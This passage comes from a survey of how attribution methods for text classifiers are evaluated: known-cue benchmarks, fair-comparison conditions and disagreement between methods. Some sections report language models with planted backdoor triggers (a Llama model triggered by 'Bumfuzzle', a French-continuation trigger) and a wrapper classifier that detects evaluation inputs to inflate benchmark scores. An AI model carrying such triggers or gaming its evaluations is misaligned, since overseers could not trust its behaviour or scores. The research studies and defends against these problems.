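$TP$ is the total of the positive attribution scores in sentences of the target class, and $TN$ is the total size of the negative scores in the other sentences. $FP$ and $FN$ are the corresponding totals for scores with the wrong sign for their sentence. Each sentence's contribution is divided by its length. Random attributions get about 0.5.

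On DistilBERT classifiers, integrated gradients scored 0.918 on SST-2, 0.830 on IMDB and 0.943 on tweets labelled with six emotions. LIME scored 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845, slightly higher only on IMDB. Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a reference input and the text, scored close to 0.5 on all three, as did the gradient, gradient times input and DeepLIFT.

The gradient's failure here is compatible with its success in BERT. TextFocus requires signed scores, and the gradient's length has no sign, so Mariotti and colleagues averaged the gradient over the embedding instead. This averaging had also failed to find shortcuts.

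A sentence's class doesn't show which of its words matter. A method would get full marks if it gave every word in the negative sentences the same positive score and every word in the others the same negative score. Another method would lose marks for correctly reporting that the classifier used criticism in a positive review. Mariotti and colleagues reduce this problem by using only sentences that the classifier labels correctly. They also ran integrated gradients on a network with random weights and got 0.51, so the method's high scores do depend on what the classifier has learned.

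### When the known answer is an association in the data

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) rewrote 1,610 sentences from plot summaries in female, male and non-binary forms. One version of the dataset changes only the words for the subject, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". Another changes every gendered word, so "Aunt" also becomes "Uncle". A classifier has to identify the form of each sentence. All other words appear equally often with each label, so only the altered words are associated with the label.

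The score is the share of total attribution that falls on the altered words. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may use only some of these words, so a method can score well by highlighting just one of two. Integrated gradients scored highest for BERT, and gradient times input scored highest for a small attention network trained from scratch on these sentences.

None of the methods beat a baseline that ignores the classifier and scores each word by its covariance with the label. That is reasonable for a test about the data, but it makes the test a poor measure of faithfulness to the classifier. For example, a pretrained model may associate kitchens with women and use the word "kitchen" to classify a sentence. A faithful attribution would give "kitchen" a high score, and the test would count that as an error.

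Scores rose when Wilming and colleagues retrained BERT's embeddings, and they think this is because retraining reduced bias left over from pretraining. It is impossible to tell from the data alone whether a low score comes from a biased classifier or a mistaken attribution, and they warn that developers face the same difficulty when debugging a model.

### When the known answer is the model's behaviour or computation

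Most of the models in *XAI-Units* are networks for tabular data, with weights that Lee and colleagues set by hand. The text model is a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. It answers chat prompts normally unless they contain the word "Bumfuzzle", when it replies with a single Chinese character. Lee and colleagues trained a second version more aggressively, which cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from about 50% to 8%. The table gives the attribution on the trigger word relative to the positive attribution in the prompt.

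| Method | Ordinary version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a word out | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order for both versions, with integrated gradients last. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the points on its path between two words' embeddings do not correspond to any text. Both versions responded correctly to the trigger in every test, but their scores are very different. We therefore cannot determine from identical responses to a trigger how much attribution it should receive.

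Checking whether an attribution is correct requires knowing how the model computes its output. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of LSTMs by hand for tasks on strings of letters. One task is to decide whether a string contains any of four ordered pairs, such as "a" somewhere before "b". In "aacb", both copies of "a" and the "b" matter, but the "c" does not. All five methods Hao tested, including the gradient, integrated gradients and leaving a letter out, produced some wrong scores.

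One of Hao's networks counts the "b"s that have an "a" anywhere before them. Blanking out either "a" in "aacb" leaves the count at one, so the leave-one-out method gives each "a" a score of zero. Another network solves the same task by tracking states, and its attributions are different even though both networks are always right.

| Test | What the experimenter knows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
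| Bastings and colleagues | The network uses the inserted shortcut | Whether it uses both tokens of a pair |
| TextFocus | The class of each sentence | Which words the classifier uses |
| GECOBench | Which words are associated with the label | Whether the classifier uses them |
| XAI-Units, text model | How the model responds to the trigger | How it computes the response |
| Hand-set networks | Every step of the computation | How to share credit between interacting inputs |

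Only the last row shows which words the model used, because networks that give the same outputs on the test texts can calculate them from different words. Even when the computation is known, a scoring rule has to divide credit between inputs that work together. Suppose an input $x = 1$ has a weight of 1, which rises to 3 when a second input $c$ is present. With both present, the output is 3. Lee and colleagues define the correct answer by removing $x$ first, which gives $x$ a score of 3 and $c$ a score of 0. Shapley values average over both orders of removal, which gives $x$ a score of 2 and $c$ a score of 1. In *XAI-Units*, integrated gradients had no error on networks of this kind and Shapley sampling had an average squared error of 0.073. This difference reflects the choice of rule, since both answers follow from the same computation. A known computation can still prove that a method is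 wrong if it gives credit to an input that plays no part, such as the "c" in "aacb".

### Whether the results carry over to natural text

The main objection to these tests is that inserted cues are simpler than natural ones. An invented token always determines the label and has no other meaning, while a natural cue is an ordinary word that predicts the label only some of the time and overlaps with other evidence. Hand-set networks are even less like real classifiers. Bastings and colleagues say they planted shortcuts in real datasets for this reason, and they used two-token rules because natural shortcuts often involve several words. Lee and colleagues accept that results on hand-set networks may not apply to real classifiers, but argue that only hand-set networks are guaranteed to match the known answer.

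Another reply is that a method is unlikely to find a hard cue if it misses an easy one. This is plausible for the single token, but a simple network can also be unusually hard to attribute correctly. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, where some inputs cancel the effect of others, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-set network but 0.060 on a trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-set network cancels an input by driving a single unit to zero, where the gradient vanishes, while training spreads the cancellation over many units.

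Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more realistic cue, actors' names in film reviews. They trained GPT-2 on reviews in which one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, each in about 0.3% of the texts. Putting the "bad" actor in positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor in negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the texts and agreed with the label 80% of the time.

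Eshuijs and colleagues then traced the shortcut inside the network. They ran it on a review with the "bad" actor, replaced selected internal activations with those from the same review with a neutral name, and observed how the output changed. The actor's effect passed mainly through the first feed-forward layer and a few attention heads in the last layers. They checked this by running the network on reviews with a neutral name and inserting only these components' activations from the versions with the "bad" actor, which reproduced 57% of the actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. Part of the computation is therefore known in a network that learned its own weights.

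Eshuijs and colleagues used these findings to build Head-based Token Attribution, which scores each word by what it contributes through the important heads. It separated the planted actors from neutral names about as reliably as LIME, with a wider gap between the two groups of scores, and more reliably than integrated gradients. The comparison favours the new method, because they designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes this kind of cue. On reviews without planted names, it was better than the other two methods at finding the natural shortcut "4/10".

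Researchers can also start with natural cues and check whether a classifier uses them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in a dataset and kept those associated with a label. For example, in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. GPT-4o then rewrote texts to remove a pattern without changing the relation between the sentences, and another model checked the rewrites. If the classifier then assigned a lower probability to the associated label, it had used the pattern.

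BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested in this way and RoBERTa used six. RoBERTa did not use the patterns associated with contradiction that affected BERT, although both learned from the same data. In sentiment classification, neither dataset yielded a pattern that the classifiers used. These results confirm that an association in the data is weak evidence about a particular classifier, and GECOBench establishes only such an association. They also suggest a known-cue test on natural text, in which a faithful method should give the contradiction patterns that affected only BERT high scores for BERT and low scores for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava used their results to reduce the classifiers' biases, not to rank attribution methods. Their edits measure an average effect, so such a test would also have to establish that the pattern mattered in each text.

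For large language models, tests on natural text have scored attributions against weaker reference answers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) takes its expected words from an automatic grammatical parser and finds that the quality of explanations differs between model families. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the words that both GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked as evidence. Like human rationales, grammar and words marked by other models can indicate which words a model should use, but cannot show which words it used.

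*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a language model with a planted cue, a trigger that makes it continue in French. The study scores sparse autoencoder features inside the model, rather than words, by multiplying each feature's activation by its gradient. Some late-layer features can score highly because they help produce French text, even though changing them does not switch the triggered behaviour on or off. The study therefore treats attribution as supporting evidence and also tests features by removing or amplifying them.

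## What makes a comparison fair

A benchmark's ranking means little unless the methods are tested under the same conditions, whether the benchmark removes words, uses human rationales or plants cues. If one method is allowed to select more words than another, or its settings are tuned over more attempts, a higher score may reflect that advantage instead of a better explanation.

### The same output in the same units

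Methods applied to the same prediction can still explain different numbers. A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two labels, the probability is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the logits, so

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}.$$

Within one text, $p(1-p)$ is the same for every word, so the probability and logit gradients rank the words in the same order. The order can change in a lexicon averaged over many texts, because $p(1-p)$ varies between texts. It is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$, so the probability gradient gives a word in an ambiguous review about 25 times the weight of an equally influential word in a clear one.

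The methods must also explain the same label. If the word "masterpiece" led XLM-RoBERTa to classify "how not to make a movie" as positive, a method should give that word a high score when explaining the "positive" label and a negative score when explaining the "negative" label.

Language models often split words into pieces, and the way the pieces' scores are combined can change the ranking. Suppose "unforgettable" becomes three pieces that score 0.2 each, while "superb" stays whole and scores 0.5. Adding the pieces' scores puts "unforgettable" first with 0.6, and averaging them puts "superb" first. Phrases cause a similar problem, since removing ten four-word phrases can take out 40 words instead of ten. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to state what counts as a feature and whether they normalized the scores or took absolute values.

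### The same amount of text

Removing more words usually changes the classifier's output more, so Hase and colleagues average every method's score over the same shares of the text, from 5% to 50%, to make their comparison fair in this respect. Researchers should fix these shares before seeing the results, since the number of selected words also affects how much the methods appear to agree.

In soft removal tests, the number of words kept varies between methods, because the tests keep more text for a method with higher scores. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09. Both rank the words identically, but the sufficiency test keeps an average of 2.2 words for the first method and 1.4 for the second.

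The January 2026 correction by Huang and Chan raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share. Squaring the first method's scores gives exactly the second's, so after the correction the two methods get the same result at every share. The table shows the effect on soft sufficiency for IMDB reviews classified by Llama. Higher is better in both score columns, and the corrected score is the area under a curve over many shares.

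| Method | Expected words kept before correction | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

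Random scores originally came second because they kept the most text, but they came last after the correction. Attention moved from the bottom two places into the top two, as did Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a token's internal representation.

On SST-2 with Mistral, random attributions ranked first of nine on the corrected comprehensiveness score, with 0.466 against 0.431 for Grad-ELLM. Keeping the amount of text equal removes an unfair advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that a good attribution will score higher than a random one.

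### Tuning, computing time and chance

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines information from several layers of the network. They tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and chose the best number for each dataset and model, using the same scores and protocol as the main comparison. They ran most of the other methods with default settings.

Trying several settings raises the best score even when no setting is better than the others. If the scores of five settings differ only by random noise, the best will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above their common mean. Grad-ELLM's lead over DeepLIFT in average corrected comprehensiveness on Mistral was only 0.003 (0.520 against 0.517), small enough for this kind of selection to matter. In a fair comparison, researchers try a similar number of settings for every method, choose among them on one set of texts and report scores on another.

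Methods also differ in how much computation they use. Huang and Chan ran integrated gradients with 16 steps, fewer than the usual 20 to 300, and reduced the number of probes for ReAGent, a method that replaces words with alternatives from another language model. Even so, ReAGent took 17.5 seconds per IMDB review on Llama and integrated gradients took 6.45, compared with 0.32 for Grad-ELLM. Comparing methods at equal computing time suits someone who has to explain thousands of predictions, but an auditor with a single disputed decision would rather know how well each method does with as much time as it needs.

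Differences between training runs can be as large as differences between methods, as they were for LIME and the gradient in Atanasova and colleagues' masking test on film reviews. If we treat the two sets of five results as independent, the published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.27 for the gradient's lead, so either method could be better.

However, because both methods explained the same five models, calculating the difference between the methods for each model and then finding the interval for the average of the five differences is more precise. This requires the results of each run, which benchmarks should include along with the averages. Testing more reviews reduces the uncertainty about one trained model, but finding out whether the ranking holds for other models requires more training runs.

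### A search can win the test

Some removal scores can be maximized directly. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call a score *solvable* if an explanation can be defined as whatever maximizes it and then found by a search. Leaving out one word at a time already maximizes one such score, how often removing the top-ranked word changes the label, because it ranks words by exactly the change that the score measures.

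Comprehensiveness and sufficiency require a search over the order of the words. A text of 19 words, the average length in Zhou and Shah's data, has about $10^{17}$ possible orders. Zhou and Shah used a *beam search*, which tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising beginnings, extends each by one word, and repeats until every word has a place. This works because both scores are sums over successive removals or insertions, so the search can score an incomplete order.

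The table gives results for a RoBERTa classifier on SST-2. The search maximized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The last two columns come from known-cue tests. In these tests, Zhou and Shah planted a short sentence for only one label or for both, and measured the share of its words that each method found.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Words removed before the label changes (lower) | Cue found, one label | Cue found, both labels |
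|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 25.2% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 28.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 36.1% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 39.6% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Leaving a word out | 0.509 | 40.6% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 54.5% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.218 | 72.3% | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Zhou and Shah recommend using the search as an attribution method. It took 4.37 seconds per text, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one beginning took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME on the target scores. To check whether the search was exploiting peculiarities of the model, they added random noise to every method's ranking. The search lost its advantage slightly faster than the other methods, but it still had the best comprehensiveness at the highest noise level.

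The known-cue tests give a more independent check, because an attribution method cannot search for an answer it has no access to. The search scored highest when only one label had a planted sentence, but not when both did. The gradient did far worse than LIME at removal but almost as well as LIME at finding cues for both labels. A high removal score is therefore weak evidence for a method that optimizes that score, or that filters its attributions with a similar test, as *Contrast-CAT* does. Including the search in the benchmark would at least show how much scores could still improve. LIME, for example, already reached 92% of the best comprehensiveness the search found.

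### A classifier can recognize the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised removal scores without improving any explanation. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. The researchers put a BERT classifier in a wrapper with a second network that detects whether a text is intact, contains only the selected words, or is missing them. The wrapper sends intact texts to the original classifier, so their predictions stay the same. It gives the label a probability of 1 when it detects only the selected words and 0 when it detects that they are missing.

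Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. The sum of the two scores is then

$$\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus r)\big] + \big[f(r) - f(x)\big] = f(r) - f(x \setminus r),$$

which cannot exceed 1. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score was 92.4 with and without the wrapper, but the removal scores changed dramatically.

| Selected words | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sum, original | Sum, wrapped |
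|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random words scored more than twice as high with the wrapper as LIME did without it. The trick requires control of the classifier, so it is a greater threat to a leaderboard where each team submits its own classifier than to a comparison of methods on one fixed classifier. Even when nobody intends to cheat, two classifiers that agree on every intact text can get different scores because they respond differently to damaged ones.

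Explanations can game a benchmark even when it uses a separate evaluator. EVAL-X trains an independent network on randomly masked texts and measures how well that network predicts the label from the selected words. It is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the label, for example by selecting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that still get optimal scores.

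### Scores from different classifiers

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that even correct attributions can get different removal scores on different models. For example, two linear classifiers might each use four words, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the words in the correct order lowers the first classifier's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after each removal, an average of 0.75. The average for the second classifier is 0.90, which is higher only because that classifier depends mostly on one word.

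Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could achieve for the same text and model, and rescale:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

In the example, the worst order gives 0.50 for the first classifier and 0.35 for the second, so the correct attributions now score 1 for both. The limits also vary widely for trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT one.

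Across five datasets, normalizing comprehensiveness scores changed the rankings of models more than the rankings of attribution methods on the same model. Rank correlations between the original and normalized rankings were 0.25 to 0.93 for models and 0.81 to 0.99 for methods. For a single text and model, normalization cannot change the order of two methods, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number. The order can change only when scores are averaged over texts, because normalization gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores.

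Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that compared these scores across models, including one by Hase and colleagues. When Hase and colleagues trained the BoolQ classifier on incomplete texts, the best comprehensiveness their search could find fell by more than 40%. That best score is an estimate of the highest possible score, so the new training lowered the maximum, and an equally good attribution would have scored lower on the new classifier.

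Normalization takes a lot of computation because Edin and colleagues find the limits with a beam search like Zhou and Shah's. With the smallest beam that gave stable limits on most datasets, a text of 100 words needs about 50,000 runs of the model, which took about a minute for BERT. But a dataset of news articles needed a beam 200 times as wide. The limits also have the weaknesses of removal tests. If the search reaches the upper limit by producing texts that confuse the classifier, a faithful attribution will get a low normalized score.

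### Stability of the method or of the classifier

A stability test measures how much a method's attributions change after a small change to the text. Suppose a classifier gives "a superb film" a 0.95 probability of being positive but gives "a superb movie" only 0.60. The texts mean the same to a reader, but the classifier scores them differently, so a faithful method should give them different attributions. A stability test would count that difference as instability.

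Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, a paper from December 2025, propose comparing only inputs that the classifier itself treats as similar. If $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted label and $g(x)$ the list of attributions, their score is the average of

$$\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|_2 \quad\text{over inputs } \tilde x \text{ with}\quad |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta,\ \ \|x - \tilde x\|_2 \le \rho.$$

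They tested the idea on images, where ordinary small changes often failed this condition. In one example, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel changed the predicted class about half the time, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it 85% of the time. So they trained a generator to produce suitable variants of each image.

For each of three datasets, researchers compared a well-trained network with one they had stopped training early. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, an older stability score ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the other. A new score ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

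A consistent order suggests that the score depends less on the classifier, but problems remain. Kiourti and colleagues illustrate their method with $\delta = 5$, and a change of 5 in one logit can multiply the odds of a label by about 148, so outputs counted as similar may differ considerably. A classifier can also reach the same output for different reasons. In the invented five-word review, "superb moving" and "superb film" had almost the same probability, but "moving" supported the label and "film" had little effect.

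Stability is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that gives every input the same scores would be perfectly stable. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in these experiments but had the lowest faithfulness score. For text, a fairer stability test could use paraphrases that hardly change the classifier's output. It could also put all attributions on the same scale, so that a method doesn't look stable just because its scores are small.

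### An audit of the 2018 comparisons

The two studies that compared lexicons by what they predict meet several of these conditions. Both took the same number of terms from each method and evaluated every method in the same way. The first also repeated the procedure on 500 random splits of each dataset.

Before those splits, Pryzant and colleagues set aside 2,000 random examples, tried a wide range of settings, and chose those whose lexicons scored best on that sample. These examples may have appeared again in the splits, but they make up only about 1% of the complaints and 3% of the product listings, so reusing them probably had little effect. A greater concern is that tuning favors methods with more settings. The size of the text encoding in the new networks ranged from 1 to 256, while a log-odds ratio has almost nothing to tune.

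The new methods also had more chances to win, because each had two encoders and the better encoder differed between datasets. Choosing one encoder per dataset on the 2,000 examples would have made the comparison fairer. Counting wins over 500 splits does not solve this, because the splits overlap and a method with a tiny but consistent lead can win nearly all of them.

In the study of advertisements, Pryzant and colleagues ranked their earlier adversarial selector on the directed score, although its attention weights do not show which outcome a word is associated with. They acknowledge this and say that the selector's weak association with the target outcome is unsurprising. The selector did better on the informativeness coefficient alone. For phrases in high-performing job ads, it tied with directed residualization at 0.25, ahead of the convolutional selector at 0.17. For phrases in low-performing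 real-estate ads, it scored 0.25, against 0.18 and 0.16 for the new methods. A fairer directed comparison would first use the training data to assign each of the adversarial selector's words to its associated outcome.

The pairing of ads by landing page raises a more basic question about what the methods had to control for, since the brand alone cannot predict the outcome if the pairing is complete. The earlier algebra shows what remains for adjustment to do. With $Y = a + bW + cC + \varepsilon$ and equal variances for the word and the brand, the outcome is uncorrelated with the brand only if $c = -br$. Plain regression, R, then gives the word a weight of

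$$b + cr = b\,(1 - r^2),$$

which is the weight that residualized regression, RR, gives it. Regression with the brand as a variable, RC, gives it $b$. Adjustment can therefore still correct weights that are too small for words typical of one brand, and it can help if a word works better for some brands than for others. But it has no brand advantage to remove, because the pairing has already done so.

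This also changes how to interpret the retailer names that R often chose for apparel. In perfectly paired data, if a name appears in both ads of every pair, R could choose it only by chance or because its weight depended on other words in the model. If the name appears mainly in the better ad of each pair, the mention itself may attract clicks, and a copywriter could use that information. The share of retailer names is therefore an uncertain measure of failure to control for the brand.

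Splitting the ads randomly into training and test data could undo the pairing. If a brand has only one pair and its high-performing ad goes into the training data, the model learns that the brand does well and is then wrong about the other ad. With 80% of ads in the training data, a random split would separate 32% of pairs. This may be one reason why removing the brand-based preliminary prediction lowered directed residualization's informativeness coefficient, even though a balanced brand should have contributed nothing. Keeping both ads of a pair on the same side of the split would avoid the problem.

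The complaints, courses and product listings had no such pairing, and the confounds did predict the outcome for the complaints and courses. Those two datasets are therefore a better test than the advertisements of whether a method controls for confounds.

### A checklist for comparisons

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist in July 2026 for any study that reports attributions. The last column shows how far the checklist covers each condition for a fair comparison.

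| Condition | What researchers should do | In the July 2026 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Explain the same logit or probability, for the same label and trained model | Yes |
| Units | Combine word pieces by one rule, and state any change to signs or scale | Yes |
| Amount of text | Select or keep the same number of words for every method | No |
| Tuning | Allow similar numbers of attempts, on texts not used for scoring | No |
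| Computing | Report time, samples and steps, and try a larger budget | Mostly |
| Chance | Train several models and give intervals for differences between methods | Partly: seeds and uncertainty for each attribution |
| Choice of score | Include random scores and a direct search, and add a test that no method optimizes | Partly: one faithfulness score and one stability score |
| Different classifiers | Normalize removal scores before comparing them | No |
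| Stability | Compare texts on which the classifier's output is similar | No |

The differences arise because the July checklist is meant to make a single attribution reproducible and interpretable. It also lists details that a comparison needs, such as the reference input and how a word's absence is defined. Another item is a check that the attributions change when the network's weights or training labels are randomized, which would reveal a method that ignores what the classifier has learned.

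Sarpong and Commey also give a procedure for cases where two methods produce different scores. Researchers should first confirm that the methods explain the same output in the same units, then compare their reference inputs and definitions of absence, and then estimate each method's approximation error by running it with a larger budget. Sarpong and Commey consider the disagreement substantive only if the methods match on all of these.

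## Why methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagreed. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

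### Measures of agreement

Nearly all the interviewees said that the sizes of scores from different methods are not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign, and Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Let $T_a$ and $T_b$ be the sets of $k$ words with the largest scores from two methods, ignoring the sign. The *top-k overlap*, which they call feature agreement, is

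$$\frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}.$$

*Rank agreement* counts only the shared words that have the same position in both lists, and *sign agreement* counts only those with the same sign. Both also divide by $k$. A *rank correlation* compares the order of all $n$ words. One version is Kendall's $\tau$,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of words that the two methods put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders.

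Suppose methods P and Q give these invented scores to the words of a review:

| | a | superb | and | moving | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Method Q | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.45 | −0.02 |

With $k = 2$, both methods select "superb" and "moving", so the overlap is 1. Rank agreement is 0 because P ranks "superb" first and Q ranks "moving" first. Over the whole review, the methods order six pairs of words the same way and four differently, so $\tau = (6 - 4)/10 = 0.2$. Three of the four reversed pairs involve only "a", "and" and "film", which have small attributions under both methods.

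Random rankings also score differently on these measures. For two random rankings of $n$ words, the average overlap is $k/n$, which rises to 1 as $k$ approaches $n$. The average rank agreement is $1/n$ for any $k$.

### How much methods disagree on text

Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM on AG News, a set of news texts labelled by topic, and compared the top $k = 11$ features from six attribution methods, with $k$ set to a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Gradient and gradient times input had an overlap of 0.61, one of the higher values.

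Krishna and colleagues call these disagreements severe. But for a text of average length, chance would give an overlap of 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02, so 0.61 is substantial agreement. Rank agreement is also a very strict measure. If two eleven-word lists are identical and one then gains a new word at the top and loses its last word, every other word in that list moves down a place. Rank agreement falls to zero, although the lists still share ten words.

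Methods also seem to disagree more when there are more features. KernelSHAP's rank correlations with other methods were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 on the news texts, but its correlation with LIME was 0.90 on photographs divided into large patches.

A dispute about attention weights led to another set of measurements. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention does not explain a model's predictions, partly because its rankings correlate weakly with those from gradient times input and from leaving a word out. Other researchers then began to present higher correlations as evidence that their versions of attention were more faithful. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, asked whether newer attribution methods would pass the same test. They trained an LSTM with attention and DistilBERT on five datasets and compared the rankings on 500 test texts from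 each. The fuller report, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), includes these average values of $\tau$:

| Pair of methods | LSTM, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SST-2 | LSTM, SNLI | DistilBERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| DeepLIFT and integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
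| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but Grad-SHAP is based on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. Excluding pairs related in this way, the methods other than attention had an average $\tau$ of 0.43 with each other on the LSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. A $\tau$ of 0.11 means that two methods order about 55% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Attention had an average $\tau$ of 0.17 with the other methods on DistilBERT, so it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another.

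Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a test of these methods. Anyone who accepts it, they point out, must conclude that at most one of the methods comes near the ideal explanation of DistilBERT. If established methods do not correlate with each other, none of them can serve as the standard for judging attention. Explanations can also be similar even when their correlation is low. For one SST-2 extract, almost every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average $\tau$ was 0.01, for much the same reason as in the invented review.

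They also doubt that a single correct ranking exists. When two words in a sentence pair contradict each other, it is unclear which should count as more important. They write that low agreement "does not mean these methods are wrong", only that users cannot treat them as interchangeable. In the 2022 paper, they recommend that people check explanations against their own intuition, but this tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

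### Wrong explanations or different quantities

Krishna and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreement comes from error. On tabular data, they found that disagreement was similar or greater for neural networks compared with logistic regression. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so methods are more likely to produce "differently false explanations". Sarpong and Commey argue that most reported disagreements do not come from error, because methods with different references or definitions of absence compute different quantities. They write that a disagreement between such methods "reflects the choices, not the model".

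A model with only two words shows that complete disagreement is possible without any error. Let

$$f(x) = 1.0\,x_A + 0.6\,x_B,$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are 1 if words A and B are present and 0 if they are absent. Word A occurs in 90% of texts and word B in 10%. The text to explain contains both.

The gradient, leaving a word out and integrated gradients from zeros all give A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.6. Shapley values can instead use the data as the reference, by replacing an absent word with its average value. Adding word $i$ then changes the output by

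$$w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i]),$$

whichever words are already present. Word A gets $1.0 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.10$ and word B gets $0.6 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.54$. The order is reversed, so $\tau$ is −1 and the overlap for $k = 1$ is zero.

Both sets of scores are exact. The scores of 1.0 and 0.6 divide the difference between the text's output, 1.6, and the output for an empty text. The scores of 0.10 and 0.54 divide the difference of 0.64 between the text's output and the average output over all texts, 0.96. An editor who wants to lower the output by deleting one word should delete A. An analyst who wants to know why this text scored higher than most should point to B, because nearly all texts contain A.

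The difference comes from the reference, not from Shapley values themselves. Integrated gradients also gives 0.10 and 0.54 when it uses the data average as its reference.

### Methods as local approximations

Two of the researchers who worked with Krishna soon offered a general account of why methods measure different things. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight attribution methods all fit a simple linear model $g$ to the classifier $f$ around the input $x$:

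$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; E_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big].$$

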